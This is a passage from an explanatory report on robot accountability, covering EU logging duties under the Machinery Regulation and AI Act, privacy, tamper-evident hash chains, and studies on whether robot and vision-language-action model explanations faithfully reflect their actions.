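|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Interventions, and versions of safety software uploaded after the machine goes on sale | Five years after the upload | 20 January 2027 |
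| Machinery Regulation | Safety-related decisions of machines with "self-evolving behaviour" | One year after collection | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act | Automatic logs of high-risk AI systems | At least six months | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |

At the start of December 2026, therefore, neither law yet required robot manufacturers to keep these records. A Northern Ireland Assembly document confirms the January date for the Machinery Regulation.

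The European Union sets out the duties for machinery in Annex III of Regulation 2023/1230. The five-year "tracing log" could help show which version of the safety software was running at 15:04. The log does not have to include fall detector 4.2 if the manufacturer installed it before selling the robot, but a separate clause requires a machine to identify the software it needs to operate safely.

The one-year record is closer to CERNA's idea because it concerns "the safety related decision-making process", but its scope is narrow. It applies to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic", so it would probably not cover a robot that made the same mistake while following a fixed, hand-written behaviour tree. It also covers only software that performs a safety function. The software that limits the force of the robot's arm clearly does, but the software that chooses between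 assisting and calling may not, because that choice is meant to deal with a fall, not a danger from the robot. The Regulation also excludes some household appliances that other EU product laws cover, and a manufacturer might argue that a tidying robot is one of them.

Companies must keep both records "exclusively" to show a national authority, on reasoned request, that the machine conforms to the Regulation. These clauses give the woman no right to see the records, so they do little to help an injured person hold somebody to account.

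Annex III also requires a machine with self-evolving behaviour, where relevant, to communicate its planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, "such as what it is going to do and why". The Regulation elsewhere mentions "non-professional operators", so the word seems to include people whom CERNA would call users. The requirements of Annex III are mandatory, but the state of the art may prevent a manufacturer from meeting them fully, in which case the machine must approach them as far as possible. AUT-7 similarly provides for explanations "even if limited", but it lacks the legal force of Annex III.

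The AI Act sets broader duties for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 12, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The provider and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 13 requires the provider to give that organisation instructions for interpreting the system's output and, where relevant, for collecting and reading the logs. These duties concern organisations that use a system rather than people affected by it, such as the woman.

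They were due to apply from August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Systems used in listed sensitive areas now have until 2 December 2027, and AI in products covered by EU safety laws has until 2 August 2028.

The Omnibus also stopped most of the Act from applying directly to machinery, to avoid overlapping rules. The European Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the Act's rules on logging, transparency, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that the Regulation's existing safety requirements still apply in full in the meantime. Robot makers will therefore get a complete set of logging duties later than the Act originally required,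 and under a different law.

### Cars, and the right to see the evidence

Road vehicles have had standards for crash recorders for longer. IEEE published one in 2004 and revised it in 2021. Automated driving added the question of whether the person or the car was in control. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a car to record when the system is switched on or off, asks the driver to take over, or begins an emergency manoeuvre.

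Germany added a similar duty to its Road Traffic Act in 2017. The Act normally requires companies or owners to delete the data after six months, or after three years if there was an accident. The car's owner must also arrange for other people to receive the data if they need it for a legal claim arising from the accident. An injured pedestrian therefore has a right to the data that the Machinery Regulation does not give to the woman on the carpet. However, the car's record is much less detailed than a robot's trace, and can show that the system was driving without showing why it failed to brake.

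The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, may help a person injured by a robot. It covers products in general, including software, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. If the injured person presents a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

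The directive makes an existing trace far more useful, but it does not oblige anyone to create one, so a manufacturer that never recorded the two scores has none to disclose. An injured person generally has three years to sue, but the one-year record of safety decisions may be gone by then. A request to preserve the evidence soon after the injury would be a sensible precaution.

### Recording people at home

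A recorder good enough to account for an injury is also a surveillance device. It may store images of the woman in her nightclothes, her telephone calls and visits from a neighbour who never agreed to be recorded. Insurers, relatives or the police might want these records for purposes unrelated to the robot.

European data protection law applies alongside the duties to log, and the Omnibus restates this for the AI Act. In general, a company may keep only the personal data it needs, and only for as long as it needs them. One response is to store interpretations without images. In this case, however, the image is both the most intrusive entry and the best evidence of the mistake. Without it, "person fallen, confidence 0.83" would look like a correct detection.

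A better compromise is to vary the retention period. The robot could keep images for an hour on its own encrypted disk and then overwrite them, unless it had touched a person, received a stop command or heard a complaint. In those cases, it would save the images from the few minutes around the event. The woman could also have a button to save them herself, since the robot might not detect that it had hurt her. This would keep most of her daily life private, but it would fail in cases like the robot dog's, where no single event marks the harm.

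Data protection law also lets her ask a company for the personal data it holds about her. This should include images of her and might include the robot's inference that she had fallen. She might not get the scores or the design documents, and the company could withhold parts that reveal other people's information.

### A record in the hands of its owner

The manufacturer or the monitoring centre will often hold the trace that could prove it was at fault. Either might change a recorded 0.69 to 0.29 to make the decision to assist look obvious, or delete the rejected option.

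The draft standard for the ethical black box would not prevent this. Each record ends with a checksum, a short code that reveals accidental damage. But the draft specifies a non-cryptographic one, which anyone who edits the record can simply recompute. (It is also inconsistent about the length. It asks for a 64-bit code but reserves eight hexadecimal characters, which hold only 32 bits.)

A chain of cryptographic hashes, like those that identify TraceBot's records, offers more protection, because nobody can feasibly find different contents that produce the same code. For each record *rₙ*, the robot computes

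*hₙ* = H(*rₙ*, *hₙ*₋₁)

where H is the hash function and *hₙ*₋₁ is the code of the previous record. If someone changes a score, the code of that record no longer matches, and neither does any later code.

The owner could still recompute the whole chain from that point. To prevent this, the robot has to send its latest code every few minutes to an outsider, such as a regulator or an insurer. The outsider receives only a short string of characters, not images from inside anyone's home. After an accident, an investigator recomputes the chain from the stored records and compares the result with the code the outsider received. Only records made since the last transmission can still be changed without detection.

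The chain cannot show that an entry was true when it was recorded. If faulty software or a virus sends the recorder false data, the chain preserves that data. Someone must also keep the records, because a code without its record shows only that something is missing.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation addresses part of this problem by requiring machines to collect evidence of any intervention in their software or change to their configuration, whether legitimate or not. If an engineer raised the threshold to 0.85 the day after the false rescue, the robot should therefore have evidence of the change. A draft European standard on protecting machinery against corruption, listed in iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* (2026), covers tracing logs, the collection of evidence and cryptography. However, the Regulation requires protection only for software and data that are critical to the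 machine's compliance with safety requirements, and a record of why the robot preferred one plan might not qualify.

### Trade secrets

Manufacturers may object that a detailed trace would reveal how their robots work. Competitors could learn a robot's confidence thresholds, how it scores plans and when it fails.

This justifies limiting who sees a trace, but not doing without one. A court can let an independent expert examine the evidence in confidence and report only the findings. The Omnibus takes a similar approach when the EU's AI Office investigates a company under the AI Act. The company may see the Office's file, but on negotiated terms that protect other people's business secrets. The Office may still disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement.

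Many questions also require less disclosure than manufacturers may fear. An investigator needs the image, the detector's confidence and the threshold to show that the robot reported a fall when the woman was only looking for an earring, but not the millions of numbers inside the detector. The conflict over disclosure is sharper if she argues that the company trained the detector badly. Her expert would then need to know how often it reports a fall when someone is on the floor for another reason. The trace from one afternoon can't show that, so the expert would need the company's test results, which the company may regard as its most valuable secrets.

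### Blame that lands on the operator

A robot's record may make it too easy to blame the person nearest to it. The robot can easily log whether an operator pressed a button, but it has no record of decisions made months earlier by the designers, the managers who set staffing levels and the executives who approved the product. The recorders in automated cars show this bias clearly, because their main purpose is to establish whether the driver or the system was in control.

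In the exoskeleton case, the investigators criticised Paul for going back to work without a supervisor, and two of their three recommendations concerned people's conduct. But the recording also protected him. His manager suspected he had been too upset to control the frame, and Paul could remember little. The zeros in the recording suggested a loss of power instead.

An account of harm depends heavily on what designers choose to record about the operator's situation. In the false rescue, an entry that reads "no command from the operator" suggests inattention. But the alert came only after the arm had begun to move, so responding to it could not have prevented the arm from starting. A fair record would also include what the screen displayed, how many other alerts were open and whether a stop command would have reached the robot in time.

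The purpose of an inquiry can also affect what people tell investigators. RoboTIPS's investigators asked what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again, and did not have to decide who should pay. An operator who expects to lose their job may be reluctant to say that they ignore half the alerts because most are false, but an investigator needs to know this to prevent the next injury. Aviation generally separates safety investigations from lawsuits for this reason. Robot accidents have no investigating body comparable to aviation's, so the same trace, and perhaps the same interview, may have to be used both to prevent further accidents and to decide who should pay.

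## When a limited explanation is still true

An incomplete explanation can help a court divide responsibility, or help the woman decide whether to lie on her carpet again, but only if it is true. CERNA accepts limited explanations without distinguishing the ways they can be limited. An explanation can leave out steps, use less precise terms than the trace, or answer only some questions and still be true, but it is false if it gives reasons that did not produce the behaviour.

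An explanation is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the behaviour. The trace of the false rescue makes it possible to check four answers the robot might give the woman:

| Limitation | Possible answer | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| Steps left out | "I took hold of your shoulder because I thought you had fallen." | Yes |
| Coarser words | "I took hold of your shoulder because I thought you needed help." | Yes |
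| Only some questions covered | "I thought you had fallen. I have no record of why I thought so." | Yes |
| Reasons that did not produce the act | "I took hold of your shoulder because I couldn't reach the monitoring centre." | No |

The first answer leaves out the silence, the two scores and the rejected call, but the belief it names did lead to the rescue. The answer could still mislead her into assuming that the robot had no alternative. Faithfulness alone doesn't make a selection fair, because a manufacturer could give true explanations that leave out whatever is embarrassing.

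A less detailed explanation is safe only if it claims no more than the trace contains. "You needed help" covers both the supposed fall and the lack of a reply. "You were unconscious" is just as simple, but none of the robot's programs inferred that.

The answer about the monitoring centre is the most reassuring of the four, but it is false. The connection was working, and the robot ranked assisting higher. The answer's wording doesn't show this, so only someone who can compare it with a trace of the decision can find out.

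A faithful explanation can still report a mistaken belief, as the first answer does.

### How a language model turns a log into an answer

The rule-based tools described earlier fill in fixed sentences, so they can name only reasons that their rules find. Many newer systems have a language model write the answer, which sounds more natural and can respond to questions nobody anticipated. They typically work in four steps:

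1. The robot stores its log entries in a database.
2. When someone asks a question, a search program retrieves the entries that seem relevant.
3. The software combines these entries and the question in a prompt, together with instructions on how to answer.
4. The language model writes the answer, and the robot displays it or reads it aloud.

Wachowiak and colleagues describe systems of this kind and note that the questions these systems can answer depend on what the robot has logged. In *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions*, the language model's prompt contains an instruction to answer as if it were the robot and a description of what the robot has done in the past five minutes. In one version, a second language model then rewrites the answer to suit what the user already knows.

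An invented reason can enter at any of these steps. If the home robot never logged the rejected call and the operator asks why it didn't call first, a language model could truthfully answer that the log contains no reason, or it could make up a plausible one, such as a slow connection. Or the robot may have logged the decision, but a search for entries about "grabbing" returns the arm command and misses the fall detector's result. A rewrite for the woman might also change "confidence 0.83" to "I was sure".

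The hardest error to catch is a false "because" between two true facts. The trace records that background noise was high and that the robot chose to assist, but the noise did not raise the score for assisting. A program that only looked up each fact would still accept "I helped you at once because it was noisy", since the sentence mentions only recorded facts. To reject it, the program would need a record of which facts contributed to the decision.

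*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) provides evidence that such records help. The researchers gave a language model different kinds of information about an agent's behaviour and compared the explanations it wrote. When they supplied the path of decisions behind an action, the model invented far less. When they supplied only descriptions of the agent's state, it sometimes invented more than when it had no information about the behaviour, apparently because its explanations were more cautious without any. A log of sensor readings without decision events could therefore make a robot's explanations worse. The researchers also found no significant correlation between how much a model invented and how well it predicted the agent's next action, so a model that predicts well may still give false explanations.

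Another approach gives the language model less to work out. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that first converts recordings of a robot's work into facts in an ontology, a formal vocabulary with logical rules. The rules compare two runs of a task, for instance by how long each took and how much human help it needed, and a program turns the results into a narrative. The language model only has to shorten and simplify that narrative.

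They tested this on a laboratory task in which a person and a robot inspected computer drive cases. The language model's versions were shorter and easier to read than the original narratives, and stayed close to them in meaning according to an automatic measure of similarity. That measure is a weak test of truth, since it can rate two sentences as very similar even if one has "longer" where the other has "shorter".

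### Tests on ROS robots

These tools could reach many robots. *ROS Help Desk* (2025) cites an estimate that 55% of the commercial robots shipped in 2024, more than 915,000 machines, contained at least one ROS package.

*Can Large Language Models Assist the Comprehension of ROS2 Software Architectures?* (2026) concluded that language models can accurately answer questions about how a ROS system is structured. Nine models answered 1,230 questions about three systems, and the researchers compared the answers with correct ones they had fixed in advance. Some misinterpretations of how the parts communicate kept recurring. "Why did you grab her?" is harder to answer because the answer depends on what happened during one particular run.

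*ROS Help Desk* describes a chat tool that detects errors in a robot's log messages and helps people debug them. It can also review code and consult a growing database of errors. Such a tool may correctly name the program that reported an error but misidentify the cause. After the false rescue, it might find no error message, because no part of the robot had broken down.

*HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant test for a home robot. It first reviews earlier systems in which one language model explains the whole robot. REFLECT, for example, summarises a robot's plan, camera images and sounds, checks whether each subgoal succeeded, and then prompts a language model to explain any failure. Another gives the model all the logs of a ROS 2 robot, but its developers tested it only on navigation.

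HEXAR instead has a separate explainer for each of the robot's modules. TIAGo, a wheeled robot with an arm, had five explainers, which covered planning, navigation, speech, asking people for help, and recommending pizzas. The speech explainer fills in a template, the navigation explainer uses a language model to read filtered logs, and the explainer for requests for help calculates what would have had to be different for the request to succeed. A selector determines which explainer answers.

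Love and colleagues compared HEXAR with a system that used a single language model and one that consulted every explainer, across 180 combinations of situation and question. They knew the true cause in each case, so they could check whether an explanation included it and whether it contained anything false. HEXAR did significantly better than both on each measure, and answered faster. All the systems used the same fairly small language model, so the advantage came from how the software was organised.

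HEXAR might still struggle with the false rescue. Its selector first looks for a failed skill or an invalid plan, and the false rescue involved neither. It then uses a language model to choose an explainer based on the wording of the question, so "Why did you grab me?" could go to the arm's explainer even though the mistake was in the fall detector. HEXAR's planning explainer also relies on a language model's "common sense", which helps when the plan contains an obvious error but could also produce a sensible reason that played no part in the robot's behaviour.

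### Why a vision-language-action model has no decision events

All these systems rely on a program in the robot that handles beliefs, plans or skills it can log. A vision-language-action model may have none of these. DeepThinkVLA, a research model that controls a robot arm, has about 2.9 billion parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. It converts a worded instruction and images from two cameras into long lists of numbers. The network's layers, one after another, multiply these by the parameters and add up the results. The output is ten short movements, each described by seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper.

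If a network like this controlled the home robot, its choice at 15:04 would result from billions of such operations, and possibly none of them would compare assisting with calling the operator. Some of these networks calculate a probability for each possible next movement, which a recorder could save, but the second most probable option would usually be a slightly different arm movement rather than a call to the operator.

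The network can't simply put its choice into words either, even if part of it began as a language model. *Counterfactual VLA* (2025) points out that most of these models represent actions as internal codes with no link to language, so the language part has "no handle" for talking about them.

Engineers can still record the inputs and outputs, any text the network writes before it moves, and the numbers inside it.

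### Changing what the cameras see

An engineer who has the images, the instruction and the exact version of the network can run the network again with one thing changed. If the robot still reaches for the woman's shoulder after the engineer edits her out of the images, her presence did not trigger the movement. If it reaches for her when she is lying down but not when she is sitting, her posture probably mattered. Such an explanation would be coarse but faithful, and nobody would need to understand the network's internal numbers.

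Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, made edits of this kind for three driving networks. They removed the object that a network had named as its reason, such as a stopped truck, from every camera image that showed it. People checked and corrected the outline of each object, and the researchers discarded scenes in which a trace of it remained, such as the red glow of a vehicle's tail lights. An investigator who edits the images from 15:04 would face the same problem with the woman's shadow.

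### Networks that write before they move

Some networks generate text about the scene and the next step before they produce a movement, which researchers call embodied chain-of-thought. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a network that breaks a task such as sorting laundry into small steps in words, then turns each step into movement. In one example, it generates the step "pick up the yellow tennis ball from the table", followed by a description of how the arms and hands will move. The robot made more progress on long tasks when the network generated text first. Google DeepMind also concludes that people can use the text to inspect the robot's planned actions and predict its next steps, but bases this on qualitative evidence. The company says its newer *Gemini Robotics 2* can explain its approach while it acts.

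Such text may have no effect on the movement, because the network also receives the camera images and the instruction and may compute the movement from them alone. The text still looks very much like a decision event, since it has a time, it comes before the movement, and anyone can read it.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves a robot's performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the robot selects its action. In one example, a car's stated reason for changing lanes is that a fallen tree blocks the road. If that reason is faithful, the car should stay in its lane when the tree is removed from the scene.

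One study compared two versions of a driving network on 200 scenes, one of which had received extra training to choose better paths. The extra training often improved the path even when the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse, so better driving is weak evidence that the reasoning is true.

### Altering the text and watching the arm

The direct test of whether the written reasoning matters is to change the text and leave everything else alone. In an early experiment, letting people correct a robot's written reasoning raised its success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) describes this result and adds a more controlled test, run in simulation with DeepThinkVLA.

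They used ten tasks in the same scene, such as turning on a stove, so only the words could tell the network which task to do. They then replaced the names of objects in the instruction, the reasoning or both. "Turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". Each combination ran 600 times:

| Instruction | Written reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Written by the network | 97.3% |
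| Correct | Objects replaced | 76.5% |
| Objects replaced | Written by the network from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Objects replaced | Correct reasoning inserted | 59.3% |

The correct reasoning made many runs succeed despite a wrong instruction, and it helped to some degree in all ten tasks, which shows that the text influenced the robot's movement. But Trinh and colleagues had predicted that it would bring the success rate to within 5 to 15 percentage points of normal, and the gap was 38 points, so the text was far from fully determining the movement.

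In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the same network seven months later and got a very different result. They kept the instruction correct and changed only the reasoning, with 100 simulated runs for each type of change. The robot succeeded in 86% of runs with its own reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no reasoning. Reversing the stated action, for example from "grasp" to "release", also gave 91%. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

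The altered text changed the gripper command in 19% to 27% of the altered steps, but not in any direction that matched the new wording.

Karnik and colleagues also compared the robot's written plans with its finger movements. When the unaltered text described an upcoming grasp or release, the fingers moved as described in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and did not noticeably move in the rest. The cases without movement are weak evidence of a mismatch, since a robot may write "grasp the pot" several steps before its hand arrives. The opposite movements are harder to explain. When the text described an upcoming release, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

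The two studies differ partly because the network in the rescue test could find the right goal only in the inserted reasoning. Karnik and colleagues left the correct instruction in place, so the network could do the task without the reasoning. The studies still conflict on runs where the instruction was correct but the reasoning contained the wrong object. Success in these runs fell by about 21 points in one study and not at all in the other. Trinh and colleagues found smaller falls of 3 to 6 points on three other sets of tasks. The average fall across all four sets is about 8 points, which is near the limit of what 100 runs can detect.

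A driving network called Alpamayo 1.5 responded better to corrections. In one scene it wrote that the car should accelerate because the light for traffic going straight was green, although the car was turning left and the left-turn arrow was yellow. When Karnik and colleagues substituted reasoning that mentioned the arrow, the planned path slowed to a stop. They then built a program that detects reasoning likely to be wrong and guides the network towards better wording. On 300 difficult simulated drives, the program more than doubled the number of statements about braking, and the total reduction in speed after such statements nearly tripled. The share of drives with a collision fell from 15.3% to 10.7%.

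The same program raised the accuracy of DeepThinkVLA's statements about whether it was holding something from 69% to 90%, as judged by another AI model. Its task success rate stayed at about 78%. The robot's explanations became more accurate about the world without becoming more faithful to its behaviour.

### A text can match the movement without causing it

Manalu and colleagues altered the reasoning of four driving networks and measured how far the planned path moved. To exclude sensitivity to wording, they subtracted the effect of paraphrasing the reasoning, then expressed the result as a share of how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

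For Alpamayo 1.5, changing the meaning of the text had 14% to 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. Losing all vision is a drastic comparison, and the most effective change still moved the end of the path about 2 metres more than a paraphrase did, which matters a great deal when driving. For two other networks, AutoVLA and ORION, changing the meaning had only about 3% of the effect of blanking the cameras on average, while deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless characters had about 16%. These networks apparently needed some text there but made little use of its content.

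The researchers also checked whether a network's path went left or right when its text described a move in that direction. AutoVLA's did in 187 of 202 scenes on one set of drives, and Alpamayo 1.5's in only 71 of 155. But changing AutoVLA's text barely affected its path, so the higher agreement doesn't show that its text is more faithful. AutoVLA's input includes a driving instruction, which may have determined both the text and the path.

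The low figure for Alpamayo 1.5 may be partly due to the method, which used the side where the path ended. A car that moves slightly left within its lane on a right-hand bend still ends up further to the right.

A correct answer about causes does not guarantee a suitable path either. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on questions about causes in driving scenes, such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than chance. Models that answered more accurately did not plan better paths. When asked for a path under changed conditions, most models either over-reacted or kept to the path they had planned for the original scene.

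Agreement between text and movement is thus necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. Foutter and colleagues also prove this for a simplified model of reasoning. If the home robot wrote "resident has fallen, turn her on her side" and then did so, the record would look like a perfect explanation. To test that explanation, an engineer would have to change the text to "resident is looking for something", keep the images the same, and see whether the arm still reached for her.

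Few of the tests come that close to addressing why a robot acts. Most changed the object or the manoeuvre, which concerns what the robot does. When Karnik and colleagues reversed a stated belief by changing "is now holding" to "is now not holding", the robot's success did not measurably change.

### Looking for concepts inside the network

Researchers can also record a network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input. A single activation rarely has a clear meaning, because the network uses the same numbers for many purposes. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that re-expresses the activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers name each feature after what the inputs that activate it have in common. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) is one of several recent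 attempts to apply the method to robots. It notes that researchers studying language models can use large labelled collections of text to check what a feature means.

For the home robot, a feature that became active whenever someone lay on the floor could stand in for the missing entry "person fallen". The tracing tool would store the feature's value at 15:04:07 along with the image. But the label "person fallen" would be the researchers' interpretation, and the feature might actually respond to carpets.

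A network may also contain information that it doesn't use. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that researchers could tell from a network's activations whether it had correctly linked words to what was in front of the robot, with over 99% accuracy. The failures arose later, in the part that produces movement. A trace of those activations would have shown a correct understanding of the scene just before a wrong action. To find out whether a feature contributed to an action, researchers have to increase or suppress it and see whether the movement changes, much as other researchers do with written reasoning.

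### A decision layer above the network

One response to these results is to let a network control movement but leave important choices to a separate program whose steps can be recorded. Love and colleagues argue that modular robots provide meaningful signals between their parts, whereas a single network from camera to motor does not. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues cite the stronger view that any explainable system must rest on explicit representations.

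In the home robot, such a layer would store the belief that the woman had fallen, compare assisting with calling, and send the network an instruction such as "turn the resident on her side". The trace would then include the rejected option of calling. Trinh and colleagues found that a wrong instruction reduced success much more than wrong reasoning did, which offers some support for controlling a network this way.

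Google DeepMind's robots already have two levels. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) explains that one model plans the steps, passes them to the model that controls movement, and tracks progress. A recorder could save every instruction that passes between them. But the planning model is a large neural network, so the record would show that it had ordered the rescue but not why. A layer of written rules or a BDI agent would explain more, but not why the arm pulled as hard as it did, because that choice would remain inside the movement network.

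### Making the network itself explainable

Foutter and colleagues argue instead that training can make a network's reasoning more faithful without a separate layer. They built a program called Pinocchio that scores each link in a chain from the images to a scene description, a justification, a manoeuvre and finally the path. It also compares the justification directly with the path. Training rewards the network for consistent links.

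The trained network scored 4% higher for faithfulness than one trained with an existing method for matching reasoning to action, and 18% higher than one trained only to reduce errors in its path. These scores measure consistency, and a proof in the same paper shows that consistency cannot establish that the reasoning produced the action. In a more convincing test, which used artificially altered scenes, the network responded 1.6 times as strongly as a leading existing model to rare changes, such as an obstacle appearing or being removed.

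*Do What You Say* (2025) applies the check while the robot is running. The network writes a plan and proposes several movements, and the software selects one that is expected to carry out the plan, so the written plan influences what the robot does. The selection also produces events worth recording: the proposed movements, how well each fitted the plan, and which ones the software rejected. In effect, this adds a small decision layer after the network instead of above it. The check does not assess whether the plan was sensible, so it would have approved any movement that turned the woman on her side as planned.

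For a robot that may take hold of people, the case for an explicit layer is currently stronger, at least for the decision to touch someone. The evidence that a network's written reasoning governs its movement varies too much between networks, and even between studies of the same network, for a manufacturer to assume that it does. A robot without such a layer can still give the woman a limited but true explanation, such as "Before I moved, I wrote that you had fallen. I can't confirm that this is why I took hold of you."

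## What deeper explanation costs

A robot can give better reasons for its behaviour if its designers add a decision layer, record more events or write explanations for more audiences. Each of these makes the robot more complex, some far more than others.

A tool's explanations are deeper when it can give reasons from further back, in finer detail and for more kinds of question. Traces that cover more time and more levels of explanation also add depth. Deeper explanation needs more processor time, storage, code and upkeep. It also adds delay and limits how engineers can build the robot.

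| Part of depth | Example of going deeper | Costs that rise most |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the causal chain | From "I thought you had fallen" back to image 81,442 | Extra code, limits on architecture |
| Fineness of events | From "plan selected" to every number the planner computed | Processor time, delay, storage |
| Time span | From the last minute to the last six months | Storage |
| Kinds of question | From "why?" to "why not?" and "what if?" | Extra code, limits on architecture, time to answer |
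| Number of levels | From one vocabulary to three | Upkeep |

Recording in finer detail and keeping the records longer both increase storage, which equals events per second × bytes per event × seconds kept. A robot that records ten times as many events per second and keeps them ten times as long therefore needs a hundred times the space.

A longer causal chain needs very little space. The rescue can be traced to image 81,442 only if the fall detector attaches that number to its result and the program that chooses a plan copies it into the decision event. The number takes up a few bytes, but the chain ends at any program that doesn't pass it on, and software bought from another company may have no way to do so.

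Recording also uses resources continuously, while composing an answer uses them only when someone asks a question.

### Storing changes instead of snapshots

Very detailed recording can slow a program down badly. Earlier tools that recorded whole runs of object-oriented programs, such as Java programs, made them 2 to 300 times slower. Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker (2017), in *Omniscient Debugging for Cognitive Agent Programs*, expected a much smaller slowdown for agent programs, because a recorder can track an agent's beliefs and goals and ignore the many small computations underneath.

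They tested this with four agents that controlled players in the shooting game Unreal Tournament 3. The agents were written in GOAL, a programming language based on beliefs and goals. For each recording method, they ran the agents ten times, for one minute each time, and counted reasoning cycles, the rounds in which an agent takes in new events and chooses what to do.

| What the tool stored | Cycles per minute, all four agents | Storage per minute |
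|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,256 | None |
| Incoming events | 3,266 | 8 MB |
| Events and changes to beliefs and goals | 2,974 | 16 MB |
| The same, plus positions in the source code | 2,937 | 21 MB |
| The agents' full state at every step | 316 | 1,560 MB |

Full snapshots used about 90% of the agents' cycles. Storing only the changes, with the code positions, used about 10% of their cycles and one seventy-fourth of the space. A programmer can still recover any earlier state by applying the changes one after another, forwards or backwards.

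Storing only the incoming events added even less overhead, but the programmer then has to rerun the agent to see what it believed. Reaching the end of a one-minute run this way took about 2.5 seconds, compared with 0.5 seconds using the stored changes. A rerun can also turn out differently if the agent makes random choices.

Koeman and colleagues had to build the recorder into the interpreter, the software that runs GOAL programs. A few extra lines in each agent program would not have been enough, because GOAL removes a goal automatically once the agent has achieved it, and no line of the program marks that change.

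A 10% loss could matter if it changed what the agents did. To check, the researchers took 126 agent systems that students had written for a simpler simulated world and ran the students' tests nearly 23,000 times. The same failures occurred with and without tracing. Tracing also didn't significantly change the number of runs needed to reproduce them, which averaged 11 for multi-agent systems and reached about 300 in a few cases.

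This is good evidence that the recorder did not change the programs' logic. It is weaker evidence about timing, which matters for the home robot because a late decision can be as harmful as a wrong one. The researchers ignored failures in which a test ran out of time, which are the failures a slower program would be most likely to cause.

### What ros2_tracing adds to a message

In *ros2_tracing*, Bédard, Lütkebohle and Dagenais (2022) measured delay directly. They placed instructions called tracepoints inside ROS 2 that write a short timestamped entry whenever a program publishes a message, receives one, or starts or finishes processing it. The tool saves long details such as topic names once, at start-up, and then refers to them by a short identifier.

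In the test, one program sent another messages of 1 to 256 kibibytes, at rates of 100 to 2,000 a second. Each of the 16 combinations of size and rate ran for an hour without tracing and an hour with every tracepoint switched on. Tracing added 0.0033 milliseconds per message on average, or between 1% and 15% of the normal delay. The figure is plausible, since a message passes ten tracepoints and each took about 158 billionths of a second in earlier tests, or roughly 0.0016 milliseconds in total.

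Bédard and colleagues ran their tests under favourable conditions. They used a desktop processor and a version of Linux adapted for precise timing, turned off power saving and gave the test programs top priority. A home robot may run dozens of programs on a small computer with power saving turned on. Even then, the delay would probably be negligible compared with the 5.6 seconds between the robot's decision and the operator's alert.

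The entries could help explain that gap. In one demonstration, a program that should have run every 100 milliseconds ran after 107.8. Bédard and colleagues added records from the operating system and found that the program had waited 9.9 milliseconds for a free processor. A later tool described in *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) uses such records to draw a graph showing which processing steps precede others.

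The trace records timing in fine detail but gives no reasons for the robot's behaviour. It would show that the planner ran at 15:04:17.5 but not that assisting scored 0.74. Engineers can define their own tracepoints to record the scores, so the mechanism's low overhead is encouraging. In simulation, Temel's framework likewise added only 0.12 milliseconds while keeping a much richer record of each decision.

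### A recorder that makes the robot miss messages

Saving the contents of messages is riskier. The standard ROS 2 recorder subscribes to a topic like any other program, so the publisher has to send it a separate copy of each message. If a topic has *n* subscribers and carries *f* messages a second, each of *s* bytes, the publisher sends *n* × *s* × *f* bytes a second, and a recorder adds another *s* × *f*.

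In *ros2probe*, Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured message loss on a nearly full connection. One laptop sent another a mixture of camera, laser and motion data modelled on a self-driving vehicle, using about 830 of the cable's 940 megabits a second. The receiving program lost no messages without a recorder, but lost 75.5% of them when the standard recorder saved every topic. Six lighter loads caused no loss under the same settings.

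Wi-Fi has less capacity to spare. In the mode that resends missing messages, recording a single depth camera raised the program's message losses from 1.8% to 41.8%. If a robot sends images to another computer for analysis, adding a tool to explain its mistakes could therefore make it worse at detecting falls.

The recording can also mislead. When Yu and colleagues made the network drop 10% of its packets, the recorder and the receiving program lost similar numbers of messages, but only 9% of the messages the program missed were also missing from the recording. An expert who finds image 81,442 in a bag therefore can't assume that the fall detector received it, so the detector itself has to record the number of the image it used.

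Their own tool, ros2probe, reads copies of the data passing through the computer's network connection, so the publisher sends nothing extra. In the test with the nearly full cable, the receiving program lost no messages. On a laptop, recording took about 3 megabytes of memory, compared with 35 megabytes for the standard recorder.

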